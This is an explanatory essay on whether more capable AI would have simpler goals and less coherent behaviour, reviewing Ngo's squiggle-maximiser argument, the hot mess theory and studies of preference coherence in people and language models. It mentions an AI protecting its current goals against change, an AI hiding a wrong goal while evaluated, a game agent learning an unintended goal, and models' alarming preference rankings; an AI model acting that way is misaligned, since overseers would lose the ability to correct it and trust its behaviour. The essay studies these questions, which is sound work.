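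Suppose a shopper chooses one basket of fruit on Monday when she could have had a second basket plus €2 worth of extra fruit. This implies that she prefers the first basket. On Tuesday she chooses the second basket when she could have had the first plus €2 worth of extra fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both choices. Economists call inferring what people want from what they choose "revealed preference". The full test also detects longer cycles, in which someone's choices put A above B, B above C and C above A.

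Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran such a test online with 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The exchange rate between the accounts changed with each decision, as the fruit prices do. At the end, the computer picked one decision, and the person received €0.25 for every point in the winning account.

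Their consistency score is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which a person's choices no longer contradict each other. Someone with no contradictions scores 1. The woman buying fruit would score 0.80, because with only €8 to spend each time, she could not have bought what she chose the other time and still had money left. The Dutch adults averaged 0.881.

The consistency score doesn't depend on what people want or how many things they want. A person who put every point into the first account all 25 times would score 1, and so would a person who always divided the points equally. The score is also almost unrelated to people's appetite for risk, which Choi and colleagues measured by the share of points put into the cheaper account. Putting more points there raises the average payment but makes it less certain. That share correlated at .11 with consistency, which is about 1% of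 the variance.

A consistent person can still choose badly, for example by favouring the account whose points cost more when both accounts are equally likely to pay. To catch people who did this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of every decision with the two accounts swapped, then tested the whole set again. The average score fell to 0.733.

### Who chooses more consistently

Better-educated people in the Dutch study scored 2.6 percentage points higher on consistency than less-educated people. People with high incomes scored 3.3 points higher than those with low incomes, and the young scored 5.1 points higher than the old. Choi and colleagues found that people who score one standard deviation higher on consistency have 15 to 19% more household wealth, and their estimates imply that a standard deviation is about 13 points. The gap between education groups is therefore about a fifth of a standard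 deviation, so a randomly chosen better-educated person would be more consistent than a randomly chosen less-educated person about 56% of the time.

Education is only a rough measure of intelligence, since people also stay in education because their parents are rich or because they enjoy it. An earlier group of students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though making 50 decisions gave them more chances to contradict themselves. They are presumably more able than the average Dutch adult, but they also took the test in a laboratory, with fewer distractions than people have at home.

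Older people's lower scores more likely come from misreading the graph, misjudging the payments or slipping with the mouse than from wanting more things than the young. Choi and colleagues list such mistakes among the possible causes of contradictory choices, along with rules of thumb and preferences that change during the test. If intelligence makes choices more consistent, it probably does so mostly by preventing mistakes, which helps people get more of what they already want.

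People can also score high by following a rule of thumb instead of weighing their options. Choi and colleagues point out that someone who finds the decisions too complicated may adopt a simple rule, such as always dividing the points equally, and be perfectly consistent as a result. The choices then hide what the person really prefers.

Ability also goes with patience. Burks and colleagues found that truck drivers with better cognitive skills were more willing to wait for a larger reward, in both the short and the long run. They were also more willing to take calculated risks. But patience is a preference, and an impatient person can still choose consistently, for example by always taking €50 now over €100 next year.

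Short-run patience affects consistency over time. Many people would take €100 today over €110 tomorrow, yet would choose €110 in 31 days over €100 in 30 days. On day 30, they will want to switch to the €100. If the abler drivers gave less extra weight to immediate rewards, they would also stick to their plans more consistently, whether they were pursuing one aim or several.

None of these experiments asked people to choose between very different aims. Both accounts in the Dutch study held money, and someone who divides points between them with perfect consistency may still choose inconsistently between a promotion and more time with their children.

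Wanting only one thing is the easiest way to be consistent, because there is nothing to trade off. A man who spends all his money on beer will pass any test of consistent choice, whatever the prices. But a cook who buys forty ingredients a week can pass too, if she adjusts to the prices without contradicting her other choices. She has far more chances to make a mistake, so she has more to gain from reasoning well, and reasoning better would not require her to give up any ingredients.

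## The argument that greater capability makes goals simpler

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the case for expecting very capable AI to want something simple. It has three premises:

1. AI systems compress their representations as they become more intelligent. (A representation is whatever a system stores to stand for something, such as a cat or a law of physics.)
2. The simplest goals resemble filling the universe with copies of one tiny pattern.
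3. Increasingly intelligent AI systems will converge on goals of this kind, because they have to represent their goals too, and compression simplifies goals along with everything else.

Ngo calls an AI with such a goal a squiggle maximiser. The squiggle might be a molecule with a particular shape that means nothing to humans. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and is better known by its older name, the paperclip maximiser. Ngo wanted to state Yudkowsky's case in terms he could make sense of himself, and did not claim to endorse it. Yudkowsky disagrees with the emphasis on compression.

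The argument concerns how simple goals are, not how many there are. Ngo points out that it works equally well for an AI with many goals. An AI that wanted to make as many as possible of each of sixteen kinds of molecule would fit his conclusion.

### Two ways to shorten a goal

Ngo treats intelligence as the ability to find patterns and use them. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph can remember "a cat on a sofa" and forget the millions of coloured dots.

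A goal can become shorter in the same way. Suppose an AI has to choose a number from 1 to 1,000 and wants one from the series 2, 4, 6 and so on. It could store a yes or a no for every number, which takes 1,000 bits. If it then learns the concept "even", and knows about a thousand concepts in total, it can store the goal as a choice of one concept. That takes only 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

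| What the AI wants | What it stores | Approximate length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any even number | A yes or a no for each number | 1,000 bits |
| Any even number | "Even" | 10 bits |
| Any even number except 46 | "Even" and "46" | 20 bits |

The AI still wants exactly the same 500 numbers after going from 1,000 bits to 10. An AI could replace lists with rules in this way any number of times without turning a wish for human happiness into a wish for squiggles. The AI in the bottom row could also save 10 bits by dropping its exception, but it would then want something different. Ngo's conclusion depends on savings like this one, which change the goal.

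Compression can also make knowledge slower to use. In a follow-up, Ngo gave the example of a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution. She could forget some facts about her animals and work them out again from the theory, but remembering them is quicker. The theory organises her knowledge without shrinking it. Ngo therefore replaced his first premise with a weaker one, that more intelligent minds have more systematic representations, in which a few simple ideas explain many particular ones. A mind like that could keep its particular wishes alongside its general ones, as the ranger keeps her facts about animals alongside the theory.

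### Why the simplest goals might be squiggles

Ngo gives two reasons for his second premise, though he says such arguments are bound to be vague and speculative. One is that a goal is simpler if an AI can evaluate it piece by piece and add up the results. An AI that wants squiggles can count them separately in every speck of space. It couldn't measure justice this way, because a speck of space is too small to contain a court or a promise. The other reason is that limits make a goal more complex. To make as many squiggles as possible in this room, an AI would need to know what a room is and whether the doorway counts. A limit taken from physics, such as the region a signal from here could ever reach, has fewer unclear cases.

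Yudkowsky gives a different reason to expect tiny patterns. If an AI values every copy of a pattern equally, making the copies smaller leaves resources for more of them. When Ngo asked him for a number, he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He had not considered the question before, and said he could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He also said that an AI's goals could turn out far more complicated than human ones if training produced preferences quickly and a good share of them survived the AI's own reflection, though he thought the second condition much less likely.

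Whether squiggles are simple depends on which concepts the AI already has, just as "Keep a kosher kitchen" is a short instruction only for people who already know what kosher means. Ngo made this point himself in an earlier essay, *Value systematization* (2023). He argued that even a superintelligence will have concepts at many scales, so "maximise power" may be fairly simple for it, and "maximise human flourishing" not much more complicated. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes human goals as concerning abstract or coarse-grained states. For example, someone who wants a clean kitchen doesn't care where each molecule of grease goes.

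Another critic doubted that a goal about the physical universe would be simple for an AI. A language model takes in and produces text, so its simplest goals might well be about text.

### Value systematisation

The 2023 essay describes how an agent's values might become simpler through value systematisation, the process of learning to treat existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares it to the way physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. A woman who is upset by whaling, oil spills and the felling of a local wood may come to think of herself as an environmentalist, and she will then also care about rivers she has never seen.

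His clearest example is utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much welfare they produce. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only because it usually makes people better off, and begin to lie whenever lying helps. Honesty has gone from a final aim to an instrumental one. Like forgetting the exception for 46, this changes what the person wants rather than just stating it more briefly.

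Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo arranges their theories by simplicity. Some utilitarians list the things that are good for people, which preserves most of what people ordinarily value but takes a long time to write out. Others count the satisfaction of any preference, including pointless ones. Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure, and the most extreme of them want to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Ngo says that once somebody knew which arrangement that was, filling the universe with it would essentially be a kind of squiggle maximising.

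Most people never go that far. Ngo's explanation is that they also want to keep the values they have, which he calls conservatism. An AI that cares about the tasks it learned in training would find squiggles an alien and undesirable goal, so even a mildly conservative AI would resist the change. Ngo expects early human-level AI to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks can be much larger than brains and have less need to save space. In his 2024 follow-up, he still found conservatism a compelling reason to doubt the third premise, since an AI has reason to protect its current goals however intelligent it becomes.

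Pressure towards simplicity can also make a value more specific. The 2023 essay describes a hypothetical AI that values resources in general and then trains in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn it just as much reward, so if money is the simpler concept, the AI may stop valuing other resources. Even if we knew that training simplifies values, we couldn't tell from that alone whether it would make them broader or narrower.

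### Objections and replies

The example of the even numbers comes from a critic of Ngo's argument. The critic accepted that a more intelligent AI would describe its goal more briefly, but denied that this would change the goal.

Ngo replied that some goals can't survive a better understanding of the world. Suppose a man who believes the earth is flat wants to reach its edge. Once he learns it is round, he can state his old goal only by describing an imaginary world in which photographs from space are fake and physics is wrong. He will more naturally adapt the goal to something simple in his new picture of the world, such as reaching the poles or going into space. Ngo thinks the same happens, less dramatically, to goals that involve untidy concepts. For example, "air" seemed to be a single substance until chemists found that it was mostly nitrogen and oxygen, with no sharp line between air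 and other mixtures.

The reply works well for goals that rest on a mistake, but many goals don't rest on one. A father who studies neuroscience learns that his daughter is an arrangement of cells with no exact boundary, and he still wants her to be happy. He doesn't have to redefine her in terms of cells, because he keeps the concept of a daughter along with the new ones. Ngo himself says that a superintelligence would keep concepts at many scales too.

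A commenter on *Value systematization* asked why anyone would want to replace three things they care about with a fourth that summarises them. The summary might speed up decisions, but a careful agent would check it against the originals. Ngo answered that when the original values conflict, they often don't determine what to do. A person who values both honesty and kindness needs some way to decide what to tell a dying friend, and a general principle provides one. Another commenter pointed out that people can also settle such conflicts by adding exceptions. Chess players' rules become more detailed and gain exceptions as the players improve. If moral judgement is a skill like chess, practice may make a person's values take longer to describe.

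Goals may also become more complex because cleverer minds can think about more things. One critic argued that a human doesn't have a more compressed representation of calculus than a mouse, because the mouse has none. A dog seems to want more kinds of thing than a paramecium, a single-celled organism, and a human more kinds than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. Even if each goal takes less space in a more intelligent mind, the whole set could still take more.

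A defender of Ngo's argument could answer that a more intelligent mind can also think of new simple goals. For example, someone who has never heard of molecules can't want to fill the universe with a particular molecule. But new concepts also make new complicated goals possible, so this doesn't show which kind an AI would adopt. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states that more capable agents can form or pursue more complex goals, such as achieving one thing without letting another happen, but being able to do so doesn't mean that they will.

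Another reason the comparison of species is weak evidence about intelligence is that evolution gave each animal wants that suited its way of life. Sheep want company, for example, while most octopuses live alone, even though an octopus can open a jar and a sheep can't. Dogs differ from paramecia in having parents, rivals and a sense of smell, and any of these may add more to what dogs want than intelligence does.

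One objection is that adults' values are more complicated than children's. The critic who raised it said that growing wiser had always brought a deeper appreciation of how intricate those values were. Ngo reported that his own brain often tries hard to simplify his moral goals. Both may be describing themselves accurately. Most people's reasoning improves far more while they are growing up than at any other time, so a general tendency towards simpler goals should be visible then, and it isn't obvious. But children also gain friends, jobs and duties as they grow up, which could hide a modest tendency to simplify.

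### What people could and could not show

Psychologists can test the first premise on people as long as it concerns beliefs. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants had to learn a rule with exceptions, and they tended to learn the simple rule before the exceptions. At the final test, 30.2% of those who had trained on tasks in no special order were still using the rule alone, compared with 22.2% of those who had progressed from simple to complex tasks and 56.9% of those who had progressed from complex to simple.

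People start with a simple strategy, but further learning made many of them use a more complex one. Abler participants would presumably learn the exceptions sooner, as they do most things. The experiment can't show whether goals would change in the same way, because the participants had a right answer to find, and no feedback corrects a person who drops an exception from what they want. Goals could therefore simplify more easily than beliefs, or they could stay complicated indefinitely without any disadvantage.

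Ngo's best evidence about human goals is his claim that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism correlates strongly with intelligence. Even if he is right, education could explain much of the correlation, since few people meet the theory outside a university. A commenter on *Value systematization* cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people stories about offensive acts that harmed nobody. Among Westerners, mainly the educated tried to base all their moral judgements on harm. The commenter suggests that scientific training taught people to systematise in general, and that they then applied the habit to morals. If so, simple ethics is partly a local custom, and an equally intelligent person brought up elsewhere might not share it.

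Critics also doubt that self-described hedonic utilitarians really want only one thing, since many of them raise families and listen to complicated music. Ngo agrees that most are not fully committed, but finds it striking that they care about hedonium at all. He also notes that people rarely try to systematise their taste in food. A philosopher who has reduced ethics to a single principle will still want to eat different things, and most of her other desires may be more like her taste in food than her ethics.

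A better test would put several hundred moral dilemmas to people of widely varying ability and count how many principles it takes to predict each person's answers. The researchers would have to allow for careless mistakes. Better-educated people chose slightly more consistently in the Dutch experiments, so a few principles might predict an able person's answers well only because that person makes fewer mistakes. The researchers would also have to compare people with similar schooling.

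No experiment on people could test the second premise, because it concerns which goals are simple for a mind with concepts that no human has. The third premise holds only if a trend continues far beyond the human range. Another commenter observed that people simplify their ethics mostly by deliberate thought, while developers shape an AI largely by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour earns more reward. So even a strong human tendency towards simple aims might have a cause that AI systems lack.

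### Whether training favours simple goals

Training often fails to determine which goal an AI learns. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that was rewarded in a video game only for collecting a coin. It instead learned to go to the end of the level, which earned the same reward during training but not afterwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training and different behaviour elsewhere. Something other than the reward must then determine which goal the AI learns, and a preference for simplicity is a natural candidate.

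Neural networks seem biased towards computing simple functions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that they learn simpler mappings from input to output more quickly. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses a finding by Mingard and colleagues that a network with randomly chosen weights (its internal numbers) already tends to compute functions with short descriptions. Developers commonly penalise large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that this strongly favours functions that a short program could compute.

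Researchers disagree about how much this explains. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that nobody has yet proved that the simplicity of an individual network makes it perform well on new data. *Solomonoff induction* questions whether the bias Mingard and colleagues found is a proxy for any universal standard of simplicity, since what is simple for one network design may not be simple for another.

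These findings also concern everything a network does, and its goal is only part of that. "Checkmate the opponent" is a short goal, but a program needs a lot of machinery to pursue it well. "Protect your king, control the centre and take undefended pieces" is longer but takes much less working out. Training that simplified the whole program could therefore favour the longer goal. Ngo raised this problem in 2023 and thought that solving it would require a more sophisticated notion of simplicity.

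*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats simplicity as one of several influences on an AI's motives. A single general motive, such as seeking reward, may take up less of a network than dozens of specific ones. But specific motives are quicker to act on, and a collection of them can earn just as much reward, especially if developers use only a few ways of scoring the AI. Such collections do worse when the AI keeps meeting new kinds of task, so more varied training should favour general motives. Current models also keep many habits from the human writing they first learned to imitate, whether or not those habits are simple.

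Experiments on language models offer only indirect evidence about their goals. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models find the general value behind a person's choices. A model might see a user repeatedly choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. It then had to predict whether the user would prefer an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. Nine models predicted the choice that fitted the underlying value only 30% of the time, and larger models did so slightly less often than smaller ones. The models usually followed the tone of voice instead, which is also a simple pattern. The test measured what models infer about users, so it provides little evidence about what the models themselves want.

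Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked 106 models survey questions about values, 150,000 times each. Within three families of models, the answers of later versions clustered more tightly than those of earlier ones, which seems to support Ngo's argument. The figures for individual models fit this pattern less well. The spread of answers was 0.150 for GPT-5 and 0.099 for the much older GPT-3.5-turbo, and it averaged 0.159 for leading closed models and 0.110 for smaller open ones. A tight cluster also doesn't show that a model's values are simple, because a model with complicated values could still give much the same answers each time.

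*Value Portrait* (2025) compared the value profiles of 44 models and found that, within a family, larger models distinguished more sharply between values such as benevolence and power, while smaller models gave all values similar scores. Interest researchers would call the larger models' profiles more differentiated. A differentiated profile is more complex than a flat one because describing it takes a number for every value rather than a single number, even though it may look like a step towards caring about one thing.

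## The argument that greater capability makes behaviour less single-minded

An AI that wanted only squiggles would still have to pursue them consistently to fill the universe with them. In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a research scientist at Google Brain, argued that people who fear such an AI assume it will be "supercoherent", meaning far more consistent in its goals than any person or institution. He proposed instead that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

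He pointed out that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their objectives keep changing and they sabotage themselves. When language models do something unexpected, it is usually something ill-conceived that depends on small details of wording or on chance, and almost never the pursuit of a clear goal of their own. He also expected complex systems to be harder to hold to one goal than simple ones.

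He added that smarter people are not clearly more coherent. The Dutch study of consistent choice is weak evidence against this, since better-educated people contradicted themselves slightly less in their choices.

### A survey of animals, people, organisations and machines

To test his hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed living things, well-known people, organisations and AI models, 60 in all. Five people then sorted the whole list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

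Within each category, the entries that one group of raters considered more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group considered less coherent. The raters also considered AI models much less coherent than living creatures of about the same intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings for coherence differed widely. This made Sohl-Dickstein suspicious of what the question had measured, and he called the survey a pilot. One critic also objected that the organisations had to be notable to get onto the list, and that either intelligence or coherence could have made them notable. As in research on eminent people, this selection could by itself produce a negative relation between intelligence and coherence, though it wouldn't explain the result for animals.

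The wording of the coherence question may have caused some of the disagreement. Raters had to judge how well a single fixed utility function (a score for how much an agent wants each outcome) could explain an entity's behaviour. They also had to judge how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a mess of self-undermining behaviour. Somebody with several lasting hobbies that never clash is hardly self-undermining. But a rater looking for one overriding goal might still have put this person near the bottom, and would then have been rating how broad the person's goals were.

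Clever behaviour is also harder to summarise. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because people understand fewer of their actions. Critics added that a capable agent has more ways to look foolish. A man who leaves the heating on with the window open seems muddled, but a thermostat that does the same doesn't, because it can't close windows.

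Even if the survey is right, an incoherent AI could be very effective. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rose tenfold while this fraction fell from 80% to 40%, effective capability would still rise fivefold. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a critical commentary, gives the example of the US Congress, which was among the least coherent organisations in the survey. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would presumably still pursue instrumental aims, even if its members got on badly.

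### How scattered a model's mistakes are

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with Hägele and colleagues to measure coherence rather than rely on opinions about it. The table shows their error-incoherence, which is variance divided by total error, for a model that answers the same multiple-choice question many times, when the right answer is A. It uses squared error, one of three versions the researchers tried, all of which gave similar results.

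| Share of answers (A, B, C, D) | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 40%, 60%, 0%, 0% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| 90%, 10%, 0%, 0% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Each wrong answer has an error of 2, with 1 for not choosing A and 1 for choosing another option. In the third row, 60% of the answers are wrong, so the total error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The model's average answer differs from the right one by 0.6 on option A and by 0.2 on each of the others. Squaring and adding these gaps gives a bias² of 0.48, and the remaining 0.72 is variance.

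The models in the second and third rows are right equally often, but the third spreads its mistakes over more options. The bottom row has the highest score even though the model is nearly always right. When all the wrong answers fall on one option, the score for a question equals the share of right answers. Error-incoherence therefore describes the pattern of the errors, and a very reliable model can have a high score.

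Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025, on tasks that included science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They found that errors were more incoherent on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. In the software tasks, errors were also more incoherent when the model took more actions. Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time to a safety question about being disconnected.

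Incoherence did not vary consistently with model size. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent as the smaller models' or more so, though this trend was noisy.

The share of error due to variance rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

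Averaging several attempts makes errors more coherent. If the model in the third row averaged eight attempts, its variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.09 while its bias² stayed at 0.48, so its error-incoherence would drop from 0.6 to about 0.16. The researchers found this pattern when they averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions. An AI that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo one action before trying another.

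The researchers expect from these results that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

### Disputes over the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, objects that scatter in wrong answers has little to do with how coherently an agent pursues its goals. A superhuman AI whose few remaining errors were random would score close to 1, as in the bottom row of the table, and could still be very good at achieving its goals. A broken model that always gave the same output would score 0. Random behaviour can even be the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an expert plays unpredictably on purpose and most of the expert's losses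 would count as variance.

The post also argues that the paper gave too much weight to cases where larger models were more incoherent. For the Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The small networks in the artificial task are also weak evidence about wrong goals, because their bias came from a lack of ability.

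The researchers accepted some of this. They replaced the term "incoherence" with "error-incoherence", and acknowledged that coherence can also mean making few errors, or making the same kind of error throughout one attempt. But they maintained that the mix of errors matters. Companies train AI to make fewer errors of every kind, and it is still unclear which kind will remain.

A defender of the paper gave a better reason to care about variance. A skilled AI with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time. The agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin did this, and its error-incoherence would have been close to 0. Mostly random errors are therefore some evidence against this kind of failure, but not against an AI that hides its goal, because it would give the right answers for as long as it was hiding.

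Longer reasoning may be more incoherent simply because models reason for longer about harder questions. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate. Another critic replied that a short argument may make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one can make any of them look plausible. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, in which the pattern comes from the questions and would appear with any model.

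The measure may also combine failures with different causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between an AI that loses track of important information during a long task, one that never looks for it, and one that has it but weighs it badly. Only the third has faulty values. The post proposes repeating the information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears, which would take little effort.

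Other work from 2026 seems to contradict the finding about reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that wrong answers often converge on a single option, more so in larger models and in those designed for reasoning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares six sizes of Qwen3, the model family that Hägele and colleagues used. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length, gave more stable answers to reworded questions.

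The results on reasoning conflict less than they seem to. These comparisons are mostly between models that reason and models that don't, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared a model's long attempts with its own short ones. When they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, errors became slightly less incoherent in every model except Sonnet 4. Being able to reason probably makes a model more consistent overall, even if it is still least consistent on the questions where it reasons longest. The results on size are harder to reconcile with the hot mess hypothesis, because the larger models were more consistent in both of these later papers.

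### Whether one scale fits a model's preferences

Another way to measure coherence is to ask models which outcomes they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked them to choose one from each pair. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices.

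They allowed for some inconsistency by giving each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the parrot's average utility is one unit above that of the property rights, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76% of the time.

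A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller models. When the largest models chose between pairs drawn from three outcomes, their choices formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

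Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in AI models and were becoming more coherent as the models grew.

This finding counts against the broader hot mess hypothesis, which predicts that a more capable model will be harder to describe with one utility function. It doesn't directly contradict Hägele and colleagues, because picking A or B takes a single step. A model could have a very stable ranking of outcomes and still act inconsistently during a task that takes hundreds of steps.

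### Tests on the models of 2026

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Versions of an outcome about a forest, for instance, might range from hardly any protection to complete protection. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should never choose the forest less often when its protection improves.

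On average, models passed only 59.5% of the comparisons between a ladder and a statement. They chose the better of two rungs about 97% of the time when they saw both together, so they weren't confused about which rungs were better. The table shows the pass rates for the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
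| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped in five of the six, most in the smallest. Larger models didn't consistently do better, since the full GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make the small ones more coherent.

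The pass rates understate the models' coherence, because a single dip on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, a model would pass only about 61% of the time. But the test is lenient in that a model passes even if its choices don't change at all from the bottom rung to the top. Opus 4.6 had notably flat results, which may partly explain its high score.

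Coherence also depended on the subject. Models using reasoning passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species but only 39% of the time on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing disagreements in the human writing they learned from.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, take this idea further by suggesting that a model may contain several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time it answers. If a model ranks A over B over C a third of the time, B over C over A another third, and C over A over B the rest, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Every answer comes from a consistent ranking, but the combined preferences form a cycle, as can also happen in elections.

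Tests of seven open models revealed cycles in their preferences that no single ranking could explain, even allowing for random noise. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but describing its judgements of which jokes were funnier took the equivalent of about three.

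If a model's choices take several rankings to explain, the cause may be muddled knowledge rather than plural values. It also took the equivalent of two or more rankings to explain four of the seven models' answers about which of two American cities had more people, and nobody has competing values about the population of a city. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found little support for the mixture explanation in a different set of moral dilemmas. Of 60 sets of choices by five models, 36 fitted a single ranking, including 10 of GPT-5.2's 12, the highest share of any model.

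Models choose more consistently when money is involved. When they chose between investment portfolios in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), their scores for avoiding cyclical preferences ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1. But Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models to put numbers on a person's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. That test measured how the models judged another person's preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about their own.

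A coherent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first reproduced the basic result of Mazeika and colleagues with seven newer models. Their utility functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The promised outcome was sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low.

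Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred work done with an added instruction to try hard 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better. The models also wrote worse when the money would go to something harmful, so the promised outcome could affect the quality of their work.

Developers train assistants to write well for almost any customer, which may keep a model's milder preferences from affecting its work. These preferences could also be more like opinions than aims. Many people can say which of two foreign charities deserves more money, though they have never worked an extra hour for either.

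### Incoherent behaviour and broad goals

An AI can behave incoherently without having many goals, though its changes of course could easily make it look as if it does. The networks in Hägele and colleagues' artificial task had a single objective, to find the lowest point of a surface, and variance still made up a larger share of their error as they grew. An AI whose only goal was to make squiggles could be just as erratic, so the hot mess hypothesis is compatible with the argument that compression makes goals simpler.

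Coherence does not imply narrow goals, because a single utility function can give weight to many different outcomes. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* ranked hundreds of outcomes, including some involving parrots and property rights, with hardly any cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A).

A well-fitting utility function doesn't show how simple a model's goals are either. Mazeika and colleagues' method gives each outcome its own average and spread, so 500 outcomes take 1,000 numbers. It would work equally well for a model that cared about only one thing and ranked outcomes by how much of it they contained, and for a model with 500 unrelated likes and dislikes. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find the smallest number of considerations, such as lives saved or money gained, that predicts the whole ranking.

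## How far the human findings bear on AI

Among school pupils, the correlation between tested ability and overall level of interest is typically about .12. Anyone who wanted to predict the goals of very capable AI from this finding would need four further premises:

1. People who pursue more kinds of thing also want more kinds of thing for their own sake.
2. Intelligence itself causes the difference.
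3. The same cause would operate in an AI that a company trains.
4. The effect continues at levels of ability far above any person's.

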